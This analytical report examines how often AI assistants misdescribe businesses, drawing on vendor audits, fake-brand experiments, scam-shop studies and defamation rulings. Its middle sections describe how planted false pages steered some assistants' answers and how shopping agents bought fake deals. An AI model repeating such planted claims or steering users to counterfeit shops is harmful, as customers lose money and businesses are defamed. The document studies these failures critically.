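### Three brands in four

Among brands that graded at least 20 facts, 75 percent found at least one false. If every fact independently had a 9.2 percent chance of being false, about 85 percent of brands that graded exactly 20 facts would find an error, as would a higher share of those that graded more. The errors must therefore be concentrated in some brands. Even if only 100 brands had graded 20 facts, chance would very rarely produce a gap this wide, so this is stronger evidence of clustering than the four repeat errors in Empirank's audit.

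A fairly ordinary spread in error rates between brands would be enough. If assistants got 4 percent of facts wrong for half the brands and 14.4 percent wrong for the other half, the average would still be 9.2 percent, and about 76 percent of brands would find at least one error in 20 facts.

Some of the clustering may come from differences between graders. One employee might reject any fact with slightly wrong wording, while another marks every fact correct. Repetition could also add to the clustering, because an outdated price that appears in five answers would count as five mistakes if the tool lists each one separately. Searchable does not say whether it merges repeats.

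### What the marks suggest about Empirank's unsettled claims

Searchable's 9.2 percent is almost five times Empirank's claim-level rate of 1.9 percent, and about three times the 3.1 percent among claims that Empirank could settle. One would expect roughly this gap if a fair number of the unsupported claims were false.

Staff reported a false-claim rate of 8.1 percent for ChatGPT. At that rate, about 102 of Empirank's 1,257 claims would be false, 78 more than Empirank found. If all 78 were among the 479 unsupported claims, about 16 percent of those would be false, and the formula would put the business-level rate near 44 percent instead of 11 percent.

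This is a rough guess and probably too high for plumbers. Searchable's clients include many software companies, and assistants make claims about these companies' funding and integrations that they wouldn't make about a plumber. Location and coverage, which matter more to a local business, had a rate of only 4.8 percent. Empirank may also have confirmed some of the missing errors because an old page matched an old detail.

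Credentials show the difference between the two methods most clearly. Empirank confirmed 19.2 percent of its 26 claims about credentials, the lowest rate for any type of claim. Staff marked 3.4 percent of credential claims false, also the lowest rate for any type. If the staff figure applied to Empirank's sample, about one of the 26 claims would be false, and nearly all of those Empirank could not confirm would be true.

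The 3.4 percent is open to doubt because Searchable's category includes awards, its clients are in different trades, and few employees want to report that their firm didn't win an award. But the graders would have to be very lenient to reverse the result. Even if they accepted three of every four false credentials, the true rate would be only about 14 percent, or three or four of the 26. Most of Empirank's unsupported credentials are therefore probably real.

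### One agency tests its own name

Seer Interactive, the marketing agency behind the phone-number study, examined only one business, itself, but in much more detail. For *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* (2026), it listed 87 attributes of the company, such as its founding year, executives and services, and wrote 1,562 prompts about them. Between 1 May and 9 June 2026, it collected 28,123 responses from six AI products, about three per prompt from each.

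| Product | Inaccurate | No answer | Accurate when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Mode | 1.7% | 24.1% | 97.8% |
| Google AI Overviews | 5.7% | 28.0% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT | 1.3% | 27.1% | 98.2% |
| Claude | 1.1% | 46.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini | 4.3% | 28.2% | 94.1% |
| Perplexity | 3.3% | 29.2% | 95.3% |
| Average | 2.8% | 31.2% | 95.9% |

The title is misleading about the refusals. Seer defines "no answer" as a response that declines or sends the user to the company, and Claude did often recommend checking Seer's website. But 80.3 percent of responses to comparative prompts also got this label. Seer's example is a question about agencies in Philadelphia that returned a long list without Seer on it, which is an answer, not a refusal.

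The published percentages imply that about a third of the responses were to comparative prompts, which produced roughly 85 percent of the "no answer" results. When asked about Seer itself, the assistants gave no answer only about 7 percent of the time and a wrong answer nearly 4 percent of the time.

Even that error rate may be too low, because Seer appears to have scored each response only on the attribute in question. An answer that named the right headquarters but the wrong chief executive would count as accurate on the headquarters.

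The errors were also highly repetitive. Of the roughly 790 inaccurate responses, 223 involved a San Diego office that Seer had closed, 109 involved services that Seer does not offer (such as reputation management), and 85 involved wrong headcounts. These three attributes account for over half the errors, and correcting a few pages might remove many of them.

Seer's error rate among answered prompts was 4.1 percent, compared with Searchable's 9.2 percent. But Seer is a 24-year-old agency that works on its own AI visibility, and its website alone supplied over 35 percent of the citations, so a plumber with a one-page site should not expect the same result.

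In Seer Interactive's *What Is AI Saying About Your Brand?*, which promotes a service for checking AI answers, John Lovett cites the study's 28,123 responses but writes that nearly 30 percent of the information is "wrong or outdated". The study's figure is 2.8 percent. Most of the other responses in Lovett's figure were non-answers.

Lovett is more careful about method, warning that a language model that does the scoring is assessing itself, and that a company's list of true facts goes stale unless someone updates it. Seer does not say who scored the 28,123 responses, but software probably did, given the number. If so, staff decided what was true and an AI checker applied their decisions, with the usual weaknesses of AI checkers.

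### Trying to correct the record

Before the test, Seer had tried to remove one claim from AI answers. Seer Interactive's *How LLMs Amplify Brand Misconceptions & How to Address Them With GEO* reports that the phrase "high account manager turnover" appeared 67 times over three months in the answers Seer tracked. Seer traced the phrase to a single client review posted on several directories. Pages with that review were among the sources for 38 percent of 1,152 answers. On three of the five review sites, it was the only review of Seer.

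Seer responded with a post giving its staff retention rate, 79.2 percent. Seer Interactive's *How AI highlighted the 1 bad review we got in 24 years* (2026) reports that Perplexity cited the post the same day, and that the turnover claim stopped appearing after two citations. By February the citations had almost stopped and the assistants no longer mentioned the 79.2 percent figure, although the turnover claim had not come back. Seer then updated the post, and the citations returned.

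With one company and no comparison group, Seer can't tell whether the post led AI systems to drop the turnover claim. ChatGPT and AI Overviews also dropped it, though neither had cited the post. They may have read the post without citing it, or their answers may have changed for an unrelated reason. For the errors it found in May and June, such as the San Diego office, Seer estimates that corrections take days to weeks if the source is a web page and months if the model learned the error in training. It does not report having tested those estimates.

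The turnover claim may have been true. A retention rate of 79.2 percent means that about a fifth of the staff left in a year, which Seer describes as average for an agency. That rate also covers the whole staff, while the claim was about account managers. Wil Reynolds, Seer's founder, admits that when the claim surfaced, "I had no metrics to know if we did or didn't." Seer still calls the claim a misconception, and someone there would probably have marked it false if it had come up in Searchable's tool.

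### Marketers and their own AI errors

NP Digital's study often appears alongside these, but it measures something else. Patel's *AI Hallucinations, Errors, and Accuracy* reports a survey of 565 US marketers and a test of 600 prompts on six assistants. NP Digital, the agency Patel co-founded, released both on 2 February 2026, according to PPC Land (2026).

The survey covers marketers who use AI in their own work. The 47.1 percent who find inaccuracies several times a week find them while writing articles, building web pages or preparing reports, so the figure does not show how often an assistant misdescribes their company to a customer. More than 70 percent spend one to five hours a week checking AI output, and 36.5 percent say that incorrect AI content has been published. Patel elsewhere gives the last figure as over 43 percent. He seems to have taken it from a different question, about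 what kinds of mistakes got through, where 43.5 percent named false information.

In NP Digital's test, people graded each answer as fully correct, partially correct or incorrect. The prompts covered marketing, general business, particular industries and consumer questions, plus a set with known answers. ChatGPT was fully correct 59.7 percent of the time. Empirank confirmed almost exactly the same share of claims, but the match is a coincidence, because an answer could fail NP Digital's standard merely by leaving something out. Claude was fully correct 55.1 percent of the time but incorrect only 6.2 percent of the time, so nearly four in ten of its answers were partially correct. Grok did worst, with 21.8 percent of its answers incorrect.

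The graders were judging general knowledge and had no inside knowledge of the answers, so the test lacks the main advantage of self-grading. It does show how much the results depend on the middle category. Searchable's tool offers only "correct" and "incorrect", so an employee who sees a list of services with one missing has to choose one of the two.

### Who grades, and what they skip

Every brand in Searchable's study was using Searchable's tool. A company that has caught ChatGPT misdescribing it has an extra reason to sign up, which would push the study's rate above that of businesses in general. But companies that watch their AI answers may also keep tidier websites, which could lower the rate.

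A dispute about Wikipedia shows how much a survey's results can depend on who takes part and how missing answers are treated. *Measuring Public Relations Wikipedia Engagement* (DiStaso, 2012) asked public relations professionals whether the Wikipedia article on their company or client contained factual errors. Of those with an article, 406 said yes, 273 said no and 310 did not know. DiStaso left out the last group and reported that 60 percent of the articles had errors. A repeat of the survey in 2013 gave 59 percent, according to the Institute for Public Relations, but it could have the same bias.

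Tony1 and Smallbones (2012), in *Spin doctors spin Jimmy's "bright line"*, an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, included the undecided respondents and got 41 percent. That figure assumes that none of the undecided respondents' 310 articles contained errors. Assuming that all of them did gives 72 percent. Tony1 and Smallbones also pointed out that nobody had asked the respondents to read the Wikipedia article and identify the errors. Tilman Bayer, who worked for Wikipedia's parent organization, told them that people who had dealt with such errors were more likely to answer the survey.

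Searchable's method is better in one respect, because each grader judges a specific statement instead of recalling a general impression. But its report omits the number of facts that staff saw and left ungraded, which are the equivalent of "don't know" answers. Staff are more likely to click on a glaring error than on a correct address. If they marked every false fact they saw but skipped half of the true ones, the real rate of false facts would be 4.8 percent, not 9.2.

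Searchable notes that the rate stays at roughly 9 percent regardless of the minimum number of facts it requires per brand. This is only mildly reassuring, because the brands that graded the most facts dominate the total at any minimum.

Businesses also have an incentive to mark unwelcome facts false and flattering ones true. In DiStaso's survey, 27 percent of those who reported errors ticked "criticisms" as one type of error, though a criticism can be unfair without containing a factual error. Searchable's clients have some reason to be honest, because the tool uses their marks in the advice it gives them. A firm that rejects a true complaint may pay to fix the wrong thing. However, nobody outside the firm reviews the marks.

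Searchable sells the tool and benefits from a high rate, but it did not do the grading, so its commercial interest is more likely to affect how the results are presented than the count.

Profound, another vendor, uses software instead of individual graders. According to Profound's *About FactCheck*, the software extracts the claims that assistants make about a client and compares them with the client's own knowledge base. This allows far larger samples, such as the 158,000 claims in Profound's *Where do inaccurate AI claims come from?*, and applies one standard to every claim. But the client still supplies the facts, so if the knowledge base lists an accreditation that lapsed last year, the software will accept an assistant's claim that the firm still holds it.

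Searchable could measure the bias directly. With its clients' agreement, it could add a few claims it already knows to be true or false to those their staff grade, such as an award the firm never won and an embarrassing court judgment that is on the public record. The share of staff who marked the award as true and the judgment as false would show how far to adjust the 9.2 percent, as with an AI checker.

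## Experiments with invented companies and fake shops

When researchers invent a business, they don't need to ask an owner what is true about it. Any founder, address or customer that an assistant supplies for the company is false, so there are no unsupported claims to argue about. Researchers can also change the pages an assistant finds and see whether its answers change, which can show what causes the errors that an audit only counts.

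These tests are limited because they use an artificial situation. Most also come from firms that sell marketing or brand protection, and both kinds of firm get good publicity when a fake fools everyone.

### One fake among five real companies

Fractl, a digital marketing agency, ran a simple experiment of this kind in 2026. It made up a company with no website and no customers, and placed it beside five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of the nine models it tested recommended the invented company in 94 to 100 percent of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs. Two others recommended it less often or added caveats. Only Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, consistently identified the company as unverifiable and explained the omission.

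Fractl supplied the search results, so the experiment covers only the last steps of a recommendation, in which the model picks names from what it has read and writes about them. Nicole Franco of Fractl likewise says the rates apply when the company "was part of the information that the model got access to".

The rates are hard to interpret because ConsumerAffairs does not report how often the models recommended the five real companies. A model that listed all six companies every time would recommend the fake in 100 percent of runs without favoring it, and one that picked three of the six at random would include it in half. So the six models either repeated nearly every company in the results or selected the fake more often than the real ones.

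Fable 5's caution might also hurt honest businesses. A real plumber with no website and one directory entry looks much like Fractl's company, so a model that leaves out every business it can't verify will leave out some honest ones. Fractl could measure this by adding a few real but barely documented firms to the simulated results.

*Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf* describes how Deana Burke launched a website for an invented deodorant brand, Morrowen, and three weeks later tested whether AI assistants would find it through their own searches. ChatGPT with search named Morrowen first in all four answers about skin irritation from baking soda and magnesium, but did not name it in answer to 13 more general questions. ChatGPT without search, Claude and Gemini never mentioned it. Overall, ChatGPT with search named the brand in 4 of 17 answers (24 percent), but that rate depends on the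 mix of questions.

Few pages probably discuss that particular kind of irritation, so a new page on it had little competition. Questions about local businesses can be just as narrow. For example, there may be only two or three pages about plumbers in Headingley who repair oil boilers on Sundays.

The Searchless Journal's *Can a Fake Brand Win in AI Search?* describes a month-long experiment by Bogdan Babiak in which 825 prompts produced 15,835 answers from five AI systems. That is enough to measure one fictional brand's visibility quite precisely, but even more answers would not show whether the result applies to other brands. Another invented brand, in a market with more competition, could do much better or worse.

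### The paperweight maker

The Ahrefs experiment added a conflict between sources. Makosiewicz (2025), in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, describes two months of tests using Xarumei, an invented maker of luxury paperweights. He put 56 questions to eight AI products: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot and Google's AI Mode. The results appeared in December 2025, so the systems tested are now at least a year old.

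At first only Xarumei's own website existed. The two ChatGPT models handled 53 or 54 of the 56 questions well. Perplexity failed about 40 percent, confusing Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. Answers from Gemini and AI Mode often cast doubt on whether the company was real. Claude's answers always did, and it never used the website.

Makosiewicz then published an official FAQ alongside three false accounts that contradicted it and one another: a blog post, a Reddit thread by a supposed insider, and a Medium article presented as an investigation. When he asked the same questions again, Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted details in 37 to 39 percent of their answers. Gemini now placed the company in Portland, Oregon, and named its founder. The two ChatGPT models did so in under 7 percent of answers and cited the FAQ in 84 percent. Makosiewicz concluded that "the most detailed story wins,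 even if it's false."

Roger Montti disputed this later that month in Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else*. He argues that Xarumei had no history, links or reviews to mark its website as official, so a model had no basis for treating any one of the four sites as the truth and the others as false. In its FAQ, Xarumei also mostly declined to give details such as its location, staff numbers and output, while the false accounts supplied them. In addition, 49 of the 56 questions were leading. For example, a question about the defect rate of Xarumei's glass paperweights assumes that the paperweights exist and have defects.

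Montti is right about the FAQ, which is the most serious flaw in the experiment. Every false account was specific and the official one was mostly vague, so Makosiewicz can't tell whether the models favor detail over truth or use whichever page answers the question. An official page with a real-looking address and staff count would have separated the two explanations. Montti agrees with Makosiewicz that the models favor the most detailed content, but they disagree about whether the experiment ever set truth against falsehood.

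The leading questions matter less. All eight products received the same ones, so the questions alone can't explain why Gemini repeated planted details at least five times as often as ChatGPT. Customers also ask leading questions, such as why a plumber stopped offering free call-outs when the plumber never offered them.

Montti goes too far when he says there were no lies. Xarumei has no workshop in Portland, whether or not a model could have known that. ChatGPT also recognized the company's website as official. When asked about a rumoured lawsuit, it cited "the official FAQ on the Xarumei website" and said the rumour was false. Montti is right that Xarumei is a poor stand-in for Levi's, but it is a reasonable one for a plumber who opened last month and has no reviews yet. A long history does not always help a business either. Seer Interactive was more than two decades old when assistants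 began repeating a complaint from one client's review, though the complaint may have been true.

Makosiewicz also overstates his results when he writes that AI chose fiction over vague truth "almost every time". Even Gemini and Perplexity did not repeat planted details in more than 60 percent of their answers. The experiment also doesn't show that the FAQ protected ChatGPT, which had done about as well before the FAQ existed. PPC Land goes too far in concluding that answers which fit the question win regardless of a source's authority. If Montti is right that none of the four sites had any authority, the experiment can't show what happens when one does.

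Makosiewicz tested every product except AI Mode through programming interfaces. In 2026, the British fact-checking organization Full Fact published a test of chatbots that also used this method. OpenAI told Full Fact that such a test does not cover the typical ChatGPT experience, and Google made a similar point about Gemini. The objection could matter most for Claude, which may have failed to find the website because of how Makosiewicz set up the test.

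The evidence supports a narrower claim than the headline. When a question asks for a specific fact that the business's own page doesn't state, some assistants will take an answer from any page that gives one. In late 2025, assistants varied widely in how readily they did this.

### Fake shops in live answers

In September 2026, Podqi, which sells protection against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock, and checked the answers for risky websites. It planted none of the sites itself. The results reached the press in November. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57 percent recommended it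 as a place to shop, 34 percent listed it without comment and 9 percent warned against it.

Antipov (2026), in the Russian report *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, writes that Podqi collected 6,795 answers and found a risky site in about 9 percent of them. Risky sites were shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses, which a scammer could later take over. The 9 percent includes answers that only mentioned a risky site, even with a warning. About 5 percent of all answers recommended one.

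ChatGPT warned the user in 24 percent of its answers that showed a risky site. The share for all three assistants combined was only 9 percent, so Gemini and Perplexity together must have warned in roughly 3 percent of theirs. This difference is larger than the one between their overall rates, and it matters to shoppers because a risky link with a clear warning may do more good than harm.

Podqi observed live systems without experimentally changing what was on the web, so its results don't show why Perplexity did worse. Perplexity may retrieve more pages, retrieve less familiar ones, or screen pages less strictly. Podqi also had to judge which shops were risky, whereas Fractl knew its company was fake.

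The risky share fell from 12 percent in the first round to 7 percent in the second. The assistants may have improved within weeks, but a different mix of questions could account for some of the fall. The total comes to exactly 15 answers per brand from each assistant, an odd number, so the two rounds probably did not contain the same number of questions.

A narrower definition gives a much lower rate. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7 percent of 2,905 AI answers. Netcraft, a security company, counted only sites that attackers controlled, and mostly asked how to reach a brand's account pages or online services, not where to shop. Of all 20,706 links, 0.28 percent were malicious. The rate per answer is about six times higher because answers averaged about seven links each. Similarly, in Empirank's audit, 1.9 percent of claims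 were false, but those claims affected 11 percent of businesses.

Podqi's questions about international delivery and regional websites led to risky sites most often, in 16 percent of answers. Some of the brands had no regional shop, and the assistants made one up. In one answer, Perplexity presented an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the site's goods were authentic. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones.

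ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* describes a similar case from Britain, in which ChatGPT linked to copies of the Russell & Bromley and Dunelm websites that steal customers' payment details. The scam-checking service Ask Silver had reported the copies. Russell & Bromley, a shoe retailer, went into administration in January 2026 and no longer had its own website after Next bought it, so a search for its shop could find a copy but not the original.

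In several of these tests, AI tools repeated false information when no genuine page answered the question. Xarumei withheld its address in its FAQ, some brands had no regional shop, and Burke's narrow questions probably had few competing answers. Many small local businesses leave similar gaps because they have no website or a very short one. These tests do not show whether anyone fills those gaps with fakes, and Podqi's did not include plumbers.

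### When the assistant does the buying

AI agents can place orders as well as recommend products. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, published in November, tested nine models on Christmas shopping in 6,156 runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37 percent of the runs, and Claude Opus was the only one that never did.

If Manic ran each model equally often, each had 684 runs, and the eight models other than Claude Opus bought the fake deal about 42 percent of the time on average. Zero purchases in 684 runs would be strong evidence that Claude Opus resists this kind of deal, but would not show how it handles a better disguised one.

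If a model only recommends a fake shop, the customer still has a chance to notice something odd before paying, which is lost when an agent makes the purchase. So far, few people let agents buy things for them. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* that the payment company Stripe recorded only $20 million in orders by AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2026. Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, about 2,000 times as much.

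### What a citation can prove

A reader checking a citation has to find out both whether the cited page contains the claim and whether the page is right. Gemini's answer about the Portland workshop matched the Medium article, so a link to that article would have passed the first check even though the claim was false.

This limits what Empirank's comparison of recommendations with and without citations could show. Even if the small difference in confirmed claims had been statistically significant, the links themselves would not have made a claim more likely to be true.

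Some of the pages that AI models cite for recommendations are poor evidence. In *Three sites made 215,128 "best software" pages for AI. Perplexity cites them* (2026), Trellner Research asked two Perplexity models for the best products in 380 software categories and recorded 7,534 citations. About 60 percent led to websites outside the 100,000 most visited. Three of the cited sites, apparently under common control, had together published 215,128 machine-generated lists of the "best" software. None existed before December 2023.

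Low traffic alone is a poor reason to distrust a source, though. A Leeds plumber's own website would probably fall outside the top million sites, but it is still the best place to check the plumber's opening hours. The machine-made lists are more worrying, because they can rank products that nobody has tried.

### Why staged rates don't carry over

None of these percentages is an estimate of how often ordinary answers are false. For a planted falsehood to reach a customer, someone must first publish it, the assistant must retrieve it, and the model must then repeat it. Let exposure be the share of ordinary answers for which the assistant retrieves a planted page, and acceptance the share of those answers in which the model repeats it. Then

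share of ordinary answers affected = exposure × acceptance

Fractl's experiment put an invented company in the results every time and measured how often it was recommended. It did not measure how often invented companies turn up in results for ordinary questions, which has a much larger effect on the share of answers that recommend a fake than whether the acceptance rate is 94 or 100 percent. At a 97 percent acceptance rate, almost 10 percent of answers would recommend a fake if one turned up for one question in ten, but only about 0.01 percent would if one turned up for one in 10,000. The fake-deal test also does not show how often a shopper's agent will come across a fake deal.

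Podqi's figures are closer to ordinary use because the fake shops were already online and the assistants found them without help. But Podqi wrote the questions itself, and some, such as those about regional shops, were especially likely to bring up fakes. Its 9 percent figure would apply to shoppers in general only if they asked the same mix of questions about the same brands.

The difference between exposure and acceptance may also explain Gemini's mixed results. It repeated planted details in more than a third of its answers about Xarumei, but had the lowest rate of risky sites in Podqi's test. Google may be good at keeping fake shops out of the results, while the model accepts whatever gets through. The contrast could also come from newer models, since the two studies were published eleven months apart. Perplexity did poorly in both studies and in Netcraft's, so the design of any one test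 is less likely to explain its results.

Staged tests also leave out most ordinary errors. An assistant can give last year's opening hours, or treat two plumbers with similar names as one business, without reading a planted page, so a model that rejects every invented company could still send customers to a plumber's old address. Perhaps none of Empirank's 24 false claims involved a planted page.

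## What false claims do to customers and businesses

A false claim about a plumber's opening hours does no harm until a customer believes and acts on it. Surveys roughly estimate how many people ask AI tools about local businesses and trust the answers. There is much less evidence on what those people do next, and the most specific evidence on lost money comes from a lawsuit.

### How many people ask

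BrightLocal, which makes tools for local marketers, surveyed 1,002 adults for its 2026 report, *Nearly Half of Consumers are Asking AI for Business Recommendations*. It found that 45 percent of US consumers had used an AI tool to find local businesses in the past year, up from 6 percent a year earlier. ChatGPT was the most popular, used by 31 percent, followed by Google's AI Mode at 23 percent. The share who had used any AI tool for this was 64 percent among people aged 30 to 44 and 24 percent among those over 60.

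The rise is far too large to be sampling error, but it may overstate the change in behaviour. In early 2025 another BrightLocal survey found that 40 percent of consumers already used generative AI when they searched online, so some may have received local recommendations from it without thinking of them as recommendations. A change in the question's wording could also have added to the rise, but BrightLocal's article does not give the wording for either year.

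### How far they trust the answers

Among the 455 people in BrightLocal's survey who had used AI in this way, 63 percent trusted its recommendations and 10 percent distrusted them. This seems to contradict an April 2026 report from Yelp and the polling company Morning Consult that only 15 percent of US adults trust AI search results a lot, according to PPC Land.

The two results are compatible because BrightLocal and Yelp asked different people different questions. BrightLocal's 63 percent covers only people who had used AI to find a local business. Among the rest, 53 percent distrusted its recommendations, so at most 47 percent trusted them. Across BrightLocal's whole sample, then, between 29 and 54 percent trusted them. The remaining gap probably comes mostly from the words "a lot", since someone who trusts AI moderately counts toward BrightLocal's figure but not Yelp's. Yelp also asked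 about AI search in general, and people may trust an assistant to pick a restaurant but not to explain a symptom.

Yelp had a reason to publicize low trust, because its reviews compete with AI answers for readers. (It announced its licensing deal with OpenAI three months later.)

Many people say they check what AI tells them. In Yelp's survey, 63 percent double-checked results against other sources, and 88 percent of AI users in BrightLocal's survey reported some kind of check. Hartzer (2026), a search marketing consultant, takes the second figure to mean that about nine in ten people look up one of the firms an assistant names, in *AI Local Business Recommendations Went From 6% To 45% In A Year*. BrightLocal's figure is narrower. It includes the 51 percent who check whether a review cited by the AI tool is legitimate and the 37 percent who look at the review's source. Someone can do either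 without checking details about the business itself, such as a plumber's Sunday hours. Only 42 percent always compare an AI recommendation with reviews on the original site, and people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys.

A customer who does check may also land on the same outdated directory the assistant used.

### Visits and lost sales

In June 2026, Similarweb, which sells data on web traffic, published a study based on records of the pages people visit. PPC Land reports that people were 2.5 times more likely to visit a brand's website in the week after ChatGPT recommended it. Of the traffic Similarweb attributed to AI, 55.9 percent came through searches for the brand's name instead of a link in the answer. Those visits would usually appear as search engine traffic in a business's own statistics, so the owner can't easily tell how many customers ChatGPT sends.

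The 2.5 figure does not show that the recommendations caused the visits. ChatGPT tends to recommend well-known brands, which people visit more often anyway, and someone who asks about running shoes is probably about to shop for them. PPC Land does not describe the comparison group, so it is unclear how much Similarweb adjusted for either factor. OpenAI could run a convincing test by leaving a brand out of randomly chosen answers and comparing the visits that follow answers with and without it, but an outside firm would struggle to do this.

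No study appears to have measured the sales that businesses lose to false claims in AI answers. Even proof that recommendations affect visits would only show the value of being recommended, which is different from the loss caused by a false claim.

Businesses are often unaware of the errors that cost them the most money. A customer wrongly told by an assistant that a plumber is open on Sunday may complain, but one wrongly told that the plumber is closed will call someone else, and neither the customer nor the plumber will discover the mistake. An agency with several hundred misdescribed clients could estimate these losses by correcting the errors for a random half of them first, then comparing how many calls the two halves received. It would also need to confirm that the AI answers had changed.

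### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, knows more about its losses than most businesses because some customers told it why they were leaving. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that in September 2024 the company's executives searched Google and found an AI-written statement that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued it. Google cited four sources, but none of them contained the claim, according to Wolf River's complaint. One was a 2022 press release about legal action against other solar companies, and the AI had apparently confused Wolf River with them.

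In March 2025 one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the claims, even though Wolf River's chief executive had explained that they were false. A non-profit withdrew from projects worth $174,044, citing lawsuits by the attorney general. The chief executive said that competitors had mentioned the supposed lawsuit to potential customers. Some of the AI answers advised readers to file a complaint with the attorney general, and several customers did.

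Wolf River sued for defamation, the publication of a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A private plaintiff generally has to prove only negligence, a lack of reasonable care. The Volokh Conspiracy's legal blog post *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears to be a private plaintiff with evidence of real losses.

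The size of those losses is much less certain than their existence. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The cancelled contracts it itemized total about $388,000, according to PPC Land. That is less than 2 percent of the 2024 figure, and the cancellations with published dates all happened in 2025. Most of the claimed loss is therefore an estimate, and Wolf River would have to show that the missing customers did not leave for other reasons.

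No court has yet decided whether Google is liable. Google moved the case to federal court, but in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan returned it to Minnesota state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. There appears to have been no further ruling by early December 2026.

### Walters v. OpenAI

OpenAI won an earlier defamation case in Georgia, apparently the first over a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a complaint from an unrelated lawsuit. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the summary falsely named the radio host Mark Walters as the defendant and accused him of fraud and embezzlement.

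In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Cason found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT's disclaimers warned of inaccurate information, and the journalist admitted that he had not believed the accusation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). The judge also found that Walters, as a public figure, could not show actual malice.

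Much of this reasoning would not help an AI company against a business like Wolf River, because Wolf River's customers believed the accusation and a private company does not have to prove actual malice. The disclaimers could still matter, but Google's notice that generative AI is "experimental" appeared only after the user clicked "Show more", and Wolf River argues that the notice did not warn users that the text might be untrue.

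### Newer rulings

Courts have allowed two other American cases against Google to continue. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July Google failed to end Robby Starbuck's suit early. In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of a suit by James Keene proceed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Keene, an author and television producer, alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murder. Neither plaintiff is a business, and the rulings only allow the cases to continue.

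In May 2026 a regional court in Munich went further and issued an injunction against Google at the request of a publishing house and its subsidiary (LG München I, 2026). When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search then answered that it was a scam, and described dubious business practices and subscription traps. It had mixed in information about unrelated companies.

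Under earlier German case law, a search engine that just points to other people's pages has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The Munich court decided that this protection did not apply, because the overview was Google's own content. Google's AI had summarized and organized the results in its own words and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a statement is not excused just because users could disprove it with further research. It also pointed out that the overview did not warn users it might be unreliable, and that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

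The court prohibited eight of the ten claims the publishing house had listed and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The companies had not requested damages, and the court awarded none. Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that Google said it would appeal.

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's request for an injunction over AI answers that pointed users to cheap imitations of its scents. Grünecker, a law firm, sees markedly different views of a search engine's role in the two decisions (*AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). SKW Schwarz, another firm, argues in *KI Flash* (2026) that the decisions do not necessarily conflict. SKW Schwarz has the better case, because the Berlin dispute was about trademarks and unfair competition, and the AI text largely matched the pages it linked to, whereas the Munich overview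 contained accusations that did not appear in its sources.

Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026) reports that by late October, two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech. The Munich court's reasoning could plausibly extend to ChatGPT, which also writes answers in its own words. OpenAI would probably point to its disclaimers, since the Georgia judge relied on them and the Munich court noted that Google's overview had none.

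### Why a wrong opening hour is different

A wrong closing time can lose a plumber more business than an insult, but it doesn't make anyone think worse of the plumber. Defamation law generally doesn't cover such an error, because it protects reputation. The Munich court also applied a test for factual claims that damage a company's standing. Under that test, a company doesn't have to tolerate false claims of this kind, though it usually has to tolerate true ones.

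A false claim that a plumber works without a required licence would probably damage the plumber's reputation, because it suggests illegal work. A false claim that the firm has closed for good could drive away every customer who reads it without suggesting any wrongdoing. The harm also depends on context. One of the claims the Munich court prohibited was that the publisher could not be reached by phone. This sounds like an ordinary service detail, but it was part of a description of a scam.

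American law recognizes a separate claim, injurious falsehood, for false statements that cause financial loss without harming a reputation. It is usually harder to win, because the business generally has to prove a specific loss and show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A business with a small loss, such as a plumber who has lost two Sunday jobs, is unlikely to pay a lawyer to bring the claim.

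German law may offer businesses a remedy for errors of this kind. In Frankfurt, a group of doctors sued under competition law over an AI Overview that misdescribed an operation, and complained of lost clicks to their website. They lost, but the ruling leaves open the possibility that false AI information can in principle justify an injunction, according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*.

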